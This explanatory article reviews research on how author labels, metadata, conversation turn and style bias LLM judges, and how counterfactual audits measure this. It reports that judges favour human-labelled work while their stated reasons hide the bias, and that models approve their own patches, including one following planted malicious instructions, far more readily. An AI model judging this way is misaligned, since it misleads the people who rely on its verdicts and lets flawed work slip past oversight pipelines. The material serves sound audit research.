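# How author and status cues bias language model judges

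## How do language models judge work, and how do they learn who made it?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to score, compare, approve or reject work. The work may be an answer to a question, a computer program, a scientific paper or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Developers have turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language models.

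A language model's verdict on quality should depend only on the work, but the model seldom receives the work alone. A name, an account, the layout of the conversation or the writing style can indicate, correctly or not, who the author was, and this may shift the verdict. These shifts matter because such verdicts now help determine what code companies ship and what later models learn.

### Scoring one item or choosing between two

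Judging usually takes one of two forms. In pointwise judging, the model receives a single item and returns a score or a pass. Suppose a program retries a failed network request for ever, and someone has submitted a patch (a small set of changes to the code) that makes it give up after five attempts. A pointwise prompt might read:

> Below are a bug report and a patch meant to fix it. Rate the patch for correctness from 0 to 10. Reply with the number only.

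In pairwise judging, the model receives two items and picks the better one:

> Below are a bug report and two patches, A and B. Which patch fixes the bug better? Reply A, B or TIE.

Prompts in actual use are often not much longer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prints a pointwise prompt that has the judge give a whole-number score from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Its pairwise prompt allows a tie only if two responses are "truly indistinguishable". A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes a variant in which the judge also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge could not reliably answer alone.

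Pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scoring suits work where a score has to be meaningful on its own, such as grading a student's solution against a rubric. Pointwise scores are easy to convert into pairwise judgments, since any two scores yield a ranking. An author's name could affect the two methods differently. A pairwise judge may see two authors' names side by side, and favoring one puts the other at a disadvantage. A pointwise judge scores each piece of work without a comparison, and if a patch needs a 7 to pass, a half-point change can determine whether it does.

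### Where the judges sit

The use with the longest reach is in training. To improve a model's answers, developers collect preferences: records that, for a given prompt, answer A is better than answer B. A reward model is a model that learns from such records to give each answer a number, and developers then train another model to produce answers that raise the number. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the reward model's numbers *r*(A) and *r*(B) to the probability that A wins the comparison:

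P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two numbers are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half that the judge chooses A. If A's number is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the numbers until the formula assigns high probability to the recorded choices, but the formula does not represent why the judge made them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) follows this route, using the open-weight model Qwen 3 235B as the judge that labels the data. It also uses the labels for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the preferences without a separate reward model. The Japanese developers behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also used DPO. They sampled four responses to each prompt, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They discarded pairs in which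 one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer responses.

A judge can also supply the reward directly during training, in which case developers call it a generative reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in that role and found a gap between how well they judged on a fixed test and how well they worked as a source of reward. The judge can also be an earlier version of the model being trained. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude ranks possible responses and that the company can use these rankings to train future versions.

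The second large use of language model judges is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. When the tasks have no single right answer, a judge often does the grading, as in Arena-Hard Auto. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined such benchmarks and found that many widely used judges do not faithfully apply the grading scheme they are given. Their overall verdicts do not follow from their own scores on the separate criteria. Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine providers on three established test sets in 2026, criticize the way developers usually check judges. Developers measure how often a judge and a human agree exactly, which does not account for agreement by chance.

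Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub, now performs more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a process with more stages at Anthropic. Before a human colleague looks at a change, a second agent reads the diff (the list of changed lines) in a fresh context. Once the engineer opens a pull request (a request to merge the change into the shared code), several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals.

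The author is often also an AI. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and at least one AI had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them. Many AI reviewers therefore regularly judge work from closely related systems, though the same underlying model may not have done both jobs, and people may have reviewed the code too.

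Language model judges also monitor agents while they act. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each tool call (each command the agent sends to other software) and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professionals each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is wide, though the comparison comes from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Other judges assess the record afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), a British AI safety organisation, had models score 2,904 coding sessions for the severity of failures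 that its researchers had inserted, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged more harshly than Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. If scores above a threshold trigger an alert, the choice of judge therefore affects which sessions a human sees.

Peer review of research papers is the most cautious of these uses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for its 2026 conference, the artificial intelligence association AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review, at less than a dollar per paper. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, so the system was a judge only in a loose sense, and people made the decisions. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Reviewing was double-blind, meaning that authors and human reviewers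 did not know one another's names, and the organisers' final checks covered AI reviews that might reveal an author's identity. The language-processing conference EMNLP is even more cautious in its 2026 experiment, where only authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have responded to the human ones, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

Much of this is part of scalable oversight, the attempt to keep supervising AI systems effectively when their work has become too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Scalable oversight relies on model judges because developers can run more copies of a judge as the work grows, which they cannot do with expert reviewers.

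The pressure is visible at Anthropic, where the number of changes merged each day into the main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't help if that person stops checking, and Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Developers instead build oversight pipelines, which are chains of automated and human checks. A biased verdict early in the chain can keep a problem from reaching the people at the end.

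### Four channels of author cues

An author cue is anything that indicates who made the work. Such cues reach a judge through four channels. Suppose an AI coding agent wrote the patch that caps the retries at five. A judge could learn this through any of these channels.

The simplest way for a judge to learn who made a piece of work is from a statement in the prompt. A sentence such as "An AI agent wrote this patch", which the judge reads along with the code, is an attribution label. The label does not have to be true. An experimenter can replace it with "A senior engineer wrote this patch" without changing the code. The new label is also a status cue because it conveys rank.

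Even without any such sentence, the metadata may reveal the author. A patch comes from an account, on a named branch, with a description. Claude Code can add a line to the description that lists Claude as co-author, OpenAI's Codex can leave a link to its own web page, and the agent Devin works from an account with its name in it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used traces like these to identify 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents. They set aside another 1.7 million candidates, nearly all because the only evidence was a branch name beginning with something like "codex/", which any user can type. Users can also type false information into file names and submitter fields, so a judge that relies on them can misidentify the author as well as be biased by the author's supposed identity.

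How much metadata a judge receives depends on the tool around it. An agent given only the diff does not see the account name or the co-author line. Copilot's reviewer also reads linked issues and pull requests, which GitHub presents as an advantage because code can look reasonable in isolation and still fail to meet the project's requirements. This extra context is likely to include names.

The third channel is where the work appears in the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. If the model has just written the retry patch and the user asks how good it is, the patch is in the model's own turn, which shows that the model wrote it. If the user pastes the same patch into a new conversation, it is in the user's turn and could be anyone's work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared these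 arrangements across ten models. They found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Telling the model outright that it had written the work had very little effect by comparison, so the effect of a cue in one channel is a poor guide to the effect of the same information in another.

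The remaining cues are the style of the work and any other trait that points to its maker. The retry patch may have a comment above every line, long and tidy variable names, or a check for an error that cannot occur. Programmers learn to recognise such habits, and researchers have trained software to detect coding agents from patterns in their behaviour. Style may affect a judge's score even if the judge does not identify the author. Khullar and colleagues discuss earlier work that attributes models' preference for their own output to familiarity. On this account, a model gives higher scores to text that it can easily predict, which includes its own.

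Style is harder to isolate in any experiment than the other channels. An experimenter can change the label, the account name or the turn without changing the patch, but removing the comments or renaming the variables produces a different patch, perhaps a worse one.

### What counts as author bias

Author bias is a change in a judge's verdict on the quality of inspectable work when only the information about its author has changed. Work is inspectable if the judge has what it needs to assess it. The retry patch is inspectable because the judge can check in the code whether the loop stops after five attempts, and the answer doesn't depend on who wrote it. A bare claim to have measured something in a laboratory is not inspectable, so the author's record might be legitimate evidence in that case.

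The change can go in either direction, and it counts as bias even if the new verdict is more accurate. But a judge that prefers one developer's patches because more of them work is not biased.

Two better-known biases of LLM judges are unrelated to authorship. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that even the newest MiniMax model tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when answers A and B swapped places. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer. The same paper tested for it by padding responses with innocuous filler, and found it about four times as strong in the smallest judge as in the MiniMax models.

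Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists both faults, along with judges' tendency to overrate their own output and that of related models. These biases are easy to confuse in practice. If the human's patch always comes first and the AI's second, a judge that favours the first option will appear to favour humans.

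## How is an author cue's effect on a verdict measured?

To test for author bias, an experimenter shows a judge the same work several times and changes only what the prompt says about its author. This test is called a counterfactual attribution audit, and the resulting change in the verdict is called the label effect. The design comes from discrimination studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names and compare the replies.

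*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states the underlying condition in general form. Let *x* be everything the judge receives, *s*(*x*) its score, and *T* an edit that preserves the facts and logic of the answer. For an unbiased judge,

E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)]

where E stands for the average over many calls. One of the paper's edits puts "GPT-2:", the name of a weak model from 2019, in front of an answer.

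### Building the audit

In the retry patch example, the experimenter first keeps the bug report, the code and the scoring instructions the same, and removes any other trace of the author, since a leftover co-author line could contradict the label. The items also need checking. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English test answers in which a length setting had cut one model's deliberately false answers to a few words. The faulty items produced a large and statistically robust effect, so no significance test would have exposed the mistake.

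If a judge scores a patch lower under "An AI agent wrote this patch" than under "A senior engineer wrote this patch", it may be marking down AI work or rewarding seniority, and comparing the two scores cannot show which. An unlabeled version provides a baseline, but it also lacks any sentence about authorship, and such a sentence might affect the score whatever name it contains. The experimenter therefore adds a placebo label, such as an invented name with no reputation. If the score falls half a point below the baseline under both the AI label and the placebo, the drop is not specific to AI. Using several invented names is safer, because any one of them may suggest a nationality or a gender.

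In a pairwise test, each label also has to appear equally often on the first and second patches, so that position bias doesn't skew the result.

Every verdict should come from a fresh conversation. A judge that has already scored the patch under one label may stick to its earlier score or infer what is being tested. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that scores shifted when judges could see previous ones.

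The experimenter then repeats each call, because a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Each judge should see every item under every label, so that its verdicts can be compared with each other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, was preregistered, meaning that its analysis was planned before the data were collected. It made 110,571 calls and found that the strictness of its judges varied by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If one judge had scored the essays labelled as AI work and another had scored those labelled as human, a gap of that size could have hidden any label effect or been mistaken for one.

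Finally, the experimenter checks that the judge noticed the label, for instance by asking afterwards who wrote the patch, because an unchanged score could also mean that the judge overlooked it. An open question is better for this than a list that contains the answer. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. When the models chose from a list that included a fairness test, they picked that option for 74% of placebo cases, which contained no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 5% of those cases as fairness or bias tests.

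### From verdicts to numbers

For numerical scores, the basic measure is the mean score shift, which is the score under label A minus the score under label B, averaged over all items. Whether a shift is large depends on how far apart the judge scores good and bad work. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 on a five-point scale and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judges were also given the right answer, the gap grew to 3.30. A shift of 0.3 points would be about a fifth of the smaller gap and a tenth of the larger.

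For approvals and rejections, the experimenter counts changed verdicts. Suppose a judge reviews 400 patches twice, once under label A ("A senior engineer wrote this patch") and once under label B ("An AI agent wrote this patch"), with these results:

| | Approves under B | Rejects under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves under A** | 240 | 28 |
| **Rejects under A** | 8 | 124 |

The label swap changes 36 verdicts, so the flip rate is 36/400, or 9%. In 28 of those flips, the judge approves the patch only under label A, and in the other 8 only under label B. The net directional shift is (28 − 8)/400, or 5 percentage points, which is the difference between the judge's approval rates under A (67%) and B (62%).

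McNemar's test asks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would explain. If the label made no difference, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the 36 flips should split at about 18 each. The test ignores the 364 unchanged verdicts and computes

(28 − 8)² / (28 + 8) = 400/36 ≈ 11.1

Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a thousand such audits. The calculation assumes the items are independent, so ten lightly edited copies of one patch would not count as ten items.

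A flip rate also needs comparing with the rate from repeating identical prompts. Suppose the experimenter reruns the 400 prompts under label A and 30 verdicts flip, 16 towards approval and 14 towards rejection. That is 7.5%, nearly as many as on the label swap, so it would be misleading to report that the author's name changed 9% of verdicts. But the flips on the repeats nearly cancel out, leaving a net shift of only half a point, so the evidence for a label effect is the direction of the flips on the label swap rather than their number.

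If swapping the author label flips far more verdicts than repeating the judgment unchanged, but equally often in both directions, the label is helping some patches and hurting others, and these effects cancel to an average of zero.

Repeated runs have cast doubt on at least one apparent bias. Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland studied an AI verifier that checks what other AIs have extracted, with cues to their identity present. The verifier scored extractors from its own model family differently from the rest. But after an adjustment for the verifier's strictness, the difference was smaller than the verifier's own variation on a retest, a result that was robust for three of the five extractors.

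When the test includes work by both humans and AI, a mixed-effects model can separate what the label says from who really wrote the work:

score = *b*₀ + *b*_L·*L* + *b*_A·*A* + *b*_LA·*L*·*A* + *u*(item) + error

Here *L* is 1 if the label says "AI" and 0 if it says "human", and *A* is 1 if an AI really was the author. The term *u*(item) gives each item its own baseline score, which keeps a few very good or very bad items from distorting the comparison. Suppose human work averages 7.0 under the human label and 6.6 under the AI label, and AI work averages 7.2 and 6.4. Then *b*_L is −0.4, the change in human work's average score when it is labeled "AI". The true-source term *b*_A is +0.2. The interaction *b*_LA is −0.4, because the AI label lowers the average for AI work by 0.8 points, 0.4 more than it does for human work.

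*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to scores for research proposals. Attribution raised the scores for overall quality, novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. An audit that reports only a combined score may miss these effects, because they can cancel out in the average.

*b*_A deserves less trust than a coefficient for labels because an experimenter can randomly assign labels but not true authorship. It therefore mixes any reaction to the author's style with real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar objection to early tests of self-preference, which may have counted a judge's preference for its own work as bias when that work was actually better.

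### How a bounded scale can fake a bias

The scale's upper limit can also distort the interaction term. Suppose a judge scores an AI-written patch 9.8 out of 10 and a human-written one 6. Without the limit, the label "A senior engineer wrote this patch" would raise both scores by 0.5. The human-written patch rises to 6.5, but the AI-written patch gains only 0.2 because it can't score above 10.

The judge treated both patches alike, but an analyst who subtracts one gain from the other finds that the label raised the human patch's score by 0.3 points more. The analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the judge recognised the AI's style and discounted the false label. Repeating the calls does not help, because the same limit applies each time.

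This problem also arises in difference-in-differences studies, which compare the changes in two groups. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) points out that the usual assumption of linear change is inappropriate for ordinal outcomes, whose categories are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews alternatives for limited outcomes, including logit models. A logit model compares log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, but it can still produce unstable estimates when a judge approves nearly everything.

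When scores pile up at one end of a scale, a Tobit model estimates the shift on an underlying scale without that limit, treating a top score of 10, for example, as "10 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026) used personalised AI scenarios to change people's attitudes to policy risks. In one of its studies, the treatment raised the share of people choosing the top answer by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In another, the two methods gave similar results, so the scale's limit had not masked an effect.

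An audit can also check whether the shift depends on how close the starting score was to the top of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that judges' scores fell more when they started near the maximum of 5. The ceiling could partly explain this, because a score at the top can only go down. But scores that started away from the top also fell, by 0.227 points on average, so the paper concludes that the ceiling alone doesn't explain the shift.

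The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, had two LLM judges score the same conversations. One judge rarely gave a 0. Its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the other judge, and subtracting this higher baseline weakened or reversed many of the effects. Eight of its 24 comparisons were negative, compared with one of 24 for the other judge. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed, so the benchmark's ranking is more reliable than its effect sizes.

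The numerical range of the rating scale can also affect the score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range offered to judges and converted the results to a common scale. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, one change of range lowered the score by 7.5 points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) recommends checking that a finding holds on at least one other rating scale. A pilot would also help an audit of author cues by identifying work that scores near the middle of the scale, where a label could raise or lower the score.

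### When the design of the audit shapes the result

Vohra and Ravikiran's study, published in September 2026, concerns applicants' names instead of authors' names, but it is among the most thorough tests of the method. It follows up a result from an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If that pattern were general, the direction of a model's apparent bias would depend on the format of the question.

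Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage and presented each profile under 40 pairs of names that signalled race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four, across 40,726 requests. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

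The ranking task shows how an audit can produce an uninformative result. When four candidates had the same profile and differed only in race, the models ranked them equal every time, but they also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for identical profiles, so the ties don't show that the models were fair. In their own words, the models described 89% of both kinds of group as tests of fairness or bias, so the experiment could not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing four identical profiles.

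The disguised version was more informative. Candidates in a group had profiles of different quality, and the names rotated so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No prompt contained a matched pair, but averaging over many prompts isolated the name's effect. The models never declared a tie in these groups and described only 2% of them as fairness tests. The same approach would suit an author audit. The judge would see four different patches instead of one patch under four names, and the names would rotate across prompts.

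Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking. In standardised units this effect was 0.094, against 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that position mattered more. Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect once the comparison was fair, and neither did having the models submit their answers through a software function. The study's title therefore somewhat overstates its results.

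One of its checks gave a misleading result. Under reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule for that part of the study had accidentally given them weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A test designed to compare identical work can end up comparing different work if some items drop out or the schedule pairs names with items unevenly.

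The study also shows how to make a finding of no effect credible. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too imprecise to exclude zero. They also decided beforehand that they wanted to rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places, the largest in the charitable-aid benchmark. After collecting more data, they could rule it out for hiring, but not for lending or triage. An author audit that reports no bias should likewise state the smallest bias it could have detected.

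### Labels that are true, false or empty

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) audited five small open-weight models under five conditions. The models compared two summaries of a document and explained their choice. In the Blind condition, they saw no labels. The Truth condition labeled candidate 1 as the work of an LLM and candidate 2 as the work of traditional sentence-extraction software. Flip swapped these labels. Placebo used credible but uninformative badges, and Reveal-After showed the swapped labels first and then the correct ones.

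Real LLM summaries were often better than the extracted ones, so most of the tests used two paraphrases by the same language model. Two people who examined 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. With the simplest prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges never declared a tie. They chose candidate 1 this many times in 1,000 pairs:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
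|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The presence of labels changed the verdicts, but their meaning explains little of the change. The Blind and Truth columns alone would suggest a strong preference for anything labelled as LLM work, but in the Flip column candidate 2 carried the LLM label and all five judges still preferred candidate 1. Meaningless placebo badges had a similar effect on four of the judges. An appendix to the paper nonetheless describes the Flip results as a preference for the side that the label indicates. The cause of the shift is unclear, especially as Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order of the summaries.

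In Reveal-After, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after they were shown the correct labels, but this result is hard to interpret. Mistral changed 76%, although it had chosen candidate 1 every time under both Truth and Flip when it judged them separately. It may have been responding to being told of a correction more than to the labels. A control that only asked the judge to reconsider would help to settle this, but the study had none.

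The paper's proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect evidence before it can state a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passage that supports each note. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. The notes are now locked. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
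3. The scores, equally weighted by default, determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

With this protocol, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of pairs under Blind, and at nearly the same rates under Truth, Flip and Placebo. They changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal. A prompt that only listed the four criteria was not enough to keep the labels from affecting verdicts. Judges given that prompt tied 71% to 84% of pairs under Blind, but only 8% to 22% when they saw the true labels.

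However, the test makes Proof-Before-Preference look better than it should, because nearly all the pairs were equal in quality and a judge that always answered "tie" would have got a perfect score. To show that the protocol preserves good judgment, an experiment would need pairs with a known difference in quality and would have to count how often the judge still picked the better summary. The printed template also shows the labels while the judge is writing its notes, so a label could influence which evidence it chooses. The results have no confidence intervals and come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the judges developers can use now.

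## Do judges score work lower when told that an AI made it?

Judges usually score work lower when told that an AI made it, but how much lower depends heavily on the task and on how the experimenter asks for the verdict. In published experiments, the effect of the same kind of label has ranged from changing a third of a judge's choices to shifting its ratings by a hundredth of the scale.

### One story, two authors

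Some of the largest effects come from literature, where no test can settle which of two passages is better. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same styles. For each style, such as "Cockney" or "Science fiction", judges saw Queneau's passage beside GPT-4's and picked the better match.

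The judges were 556 people and 13 language models. Some comparisons carried no author labels. Others carried true ones ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and in the rest Haverals and Martin swapped the two labels. GPT-4's passage won this often:

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
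| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The difference between the last two columns is the label effect, 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Without labels, the models chose the two sets of passages about equally often. Every labeled pair had one passage labeled as human and the other as AI, so the design can't show whether the models were penalizing the AI label or favoring the human one.

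The human label also named a famous author, Queneau, so it was a status cue as well. Haverals and Martin therefore reran the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The bias was similar in size both times, so Queneau's fame can't explain much of it. All 13 models showed the bias, each more strongly than the human participants did.

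In case something about GPT-4's prose had caused the result, a second experiment used 14 models as both authors and judges. Each model wrote all 30 exercises and judged every model's versions against Queneau's, for a total of 17,596 verdicts. Judges preferred the AI passage 39.9% of the time under true labels and 65.7% under swapped ones, a label effect of 25.8 points. The effect ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across pairings of judge and author. The bias held across AI authors, but Queneau was the only human author, so the experiment could not test how the bias varies across human authors.

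### Experts, people, models and unknown sources

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested a wider set of labels on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt gave an invented source for each text: a human author, a human expert in the field, a large language model or an unknown source.

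GPT-4o, for example, chose the first story in 78% of pairs when that story had the human label and its rival had the LLM label. When the labels changed places, it chose the first story in 62%. The difference of 16 points is what the paper calls the verdict shift rate. The paper defines this as the share of verdicts that flip, but the calculation gives the net directional shift, so more verdicts may have changed. The shifts towards the first-named label, in percentage points, were:

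| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human and LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM and unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert and unknown | 18 | – | – | – |

The paper uses these numbers to rank the labels, from most to least preferred, as expert, human, LLM and unknown. Expert's first place is an inference, because that label was compared only with the unknown label, with one judge and one kind of text. The differences between the lower ranks are small. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts. Still, all the shifts have the same sign. Text labeled as written by a language model also did slightly better than text of unknown origin, whereas one might expect it to do worse if judges simply distrusted machines.

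*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, again found that judges favored the human label over the LLM label. On the stories, the shift ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google. On the factual answers, it was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. Labels seem to matter more when there is less in the text for the judge to check.

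### What judges give as their reasons

Both papers also asked the judge for a short reason with each verdict and counted how often the reason mentioned the label. In the 2025 experiment, no judge mentioned any label for any text. The judges explained their choices by clarity, fluency or completeness. In the 2026 experiment, no judge mentioned the source label in more than 2% of its reasons on average.

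The follow-up also tested other labels, and the results show that whether a judge mentions a cue does not indicate how much the cue influences its choices. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled as written in 2025 rather than 1950, but its reasons never mentioned the date. On the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25% of its reasons and showed no net shift.

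In the explanations that Haverals and Martin collected, judges described the same passage differently depending on its label. On the science fiction exercise, GPT-4o Mini praised Queneau's passage for its imaginative setting and extraterrestrial details when the labels were true, but complained that it drifted into the absurd when they were swapped. On the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials with true labels and 35 of 39 with swapped labels. Queneau's translator had spelled out the accent phonetically, which judges took as a sign of commitment under the true label and as caricature under the AI label.

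One exercise was to write a lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. Models chose it in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. Some models praised it for avoiding the letter. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 under the AI label. The counts are small, but the label appears to have influenced the models more than a plain error did.

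Haverals and Martin measured how common such reversals were by pairing the explanations that each judge gave for the same two passages under true and swapped labels. Three language models coded the 5,846 pairs for six criteria, recording which passage the judge favoured on each. When both explanations in a pair discussed rule-following, the judge switched which passage it favoured on that criterion 30.1% of the time. The equivalent rate was 13.1% for novelty and 9.0% for clarity. In 85% to 97% of the reversals, depending on the criterion, the judge favoured whichever passage was labelled as human.

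The final choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. The paper attributes all of these changes to the label, although some would probably have occurred if the same comparison had been repeated with nothing altered. But the net effect was 25.8 points, so roughly nine in ten of all the changes must have been towards the human label.

An audit that reads only the judge's reasons would miss nearly all of this bias. The complaint that phonetic spelling is hard to read is fair on its own, so a reviewer would have no cause to doubt it. A search for phrases such as "written by an AI" would miss almost every affected verdict, while a search for mentions of ethnicity would flag many of Gemma's reasons even though the label had not shifted Gemma's verdicts overall. The judges in these experiments also had to state the verdict before the reason, so the reason can't have guided the choice. An auditor can detect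 the bias only by swapping the labels and comparing the two verdicts.

### Trust in health advice

A reader of medical advice might reasonably care who wrote it, while a literary judge has only the text to go on. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions, each answered by both a human professional and GPT-4o. They labelled both kinds of answer sometimes as human work and sometimes as AI work. Forty people without medical training rated 12 answers each. Their trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 for answers labelled human and 3.67 for those labelled AI.

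Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the answers on the same questionnaire. All eight gave higher scores to answers labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. But they also preferred the answers GPT-4o had written, whatever the label. The human participants rated GPT-4o's answers higher too, by 3.85 to 3.62. An AI answer could therefore score higher because of its content even as an AI label lowered its score, and people gave their highest ratings to AI answers labelled as human.

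It is less clear here than with the Queneau passages that all of this is author bias. The questionnaire asked how readable and well structured the answer was, which a judge can see from the text. It also asked whether the judge believed the information, and the author's profession can be legitimate evidence for that. Sun and colleagues averaged these items into one score, which therefore mixes justified and unjustified responses to the label.

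They also tracked the eyes of the 40 participants, who looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when it was "AI". The human label may have reassured them, and the AI label may have made them check the text.

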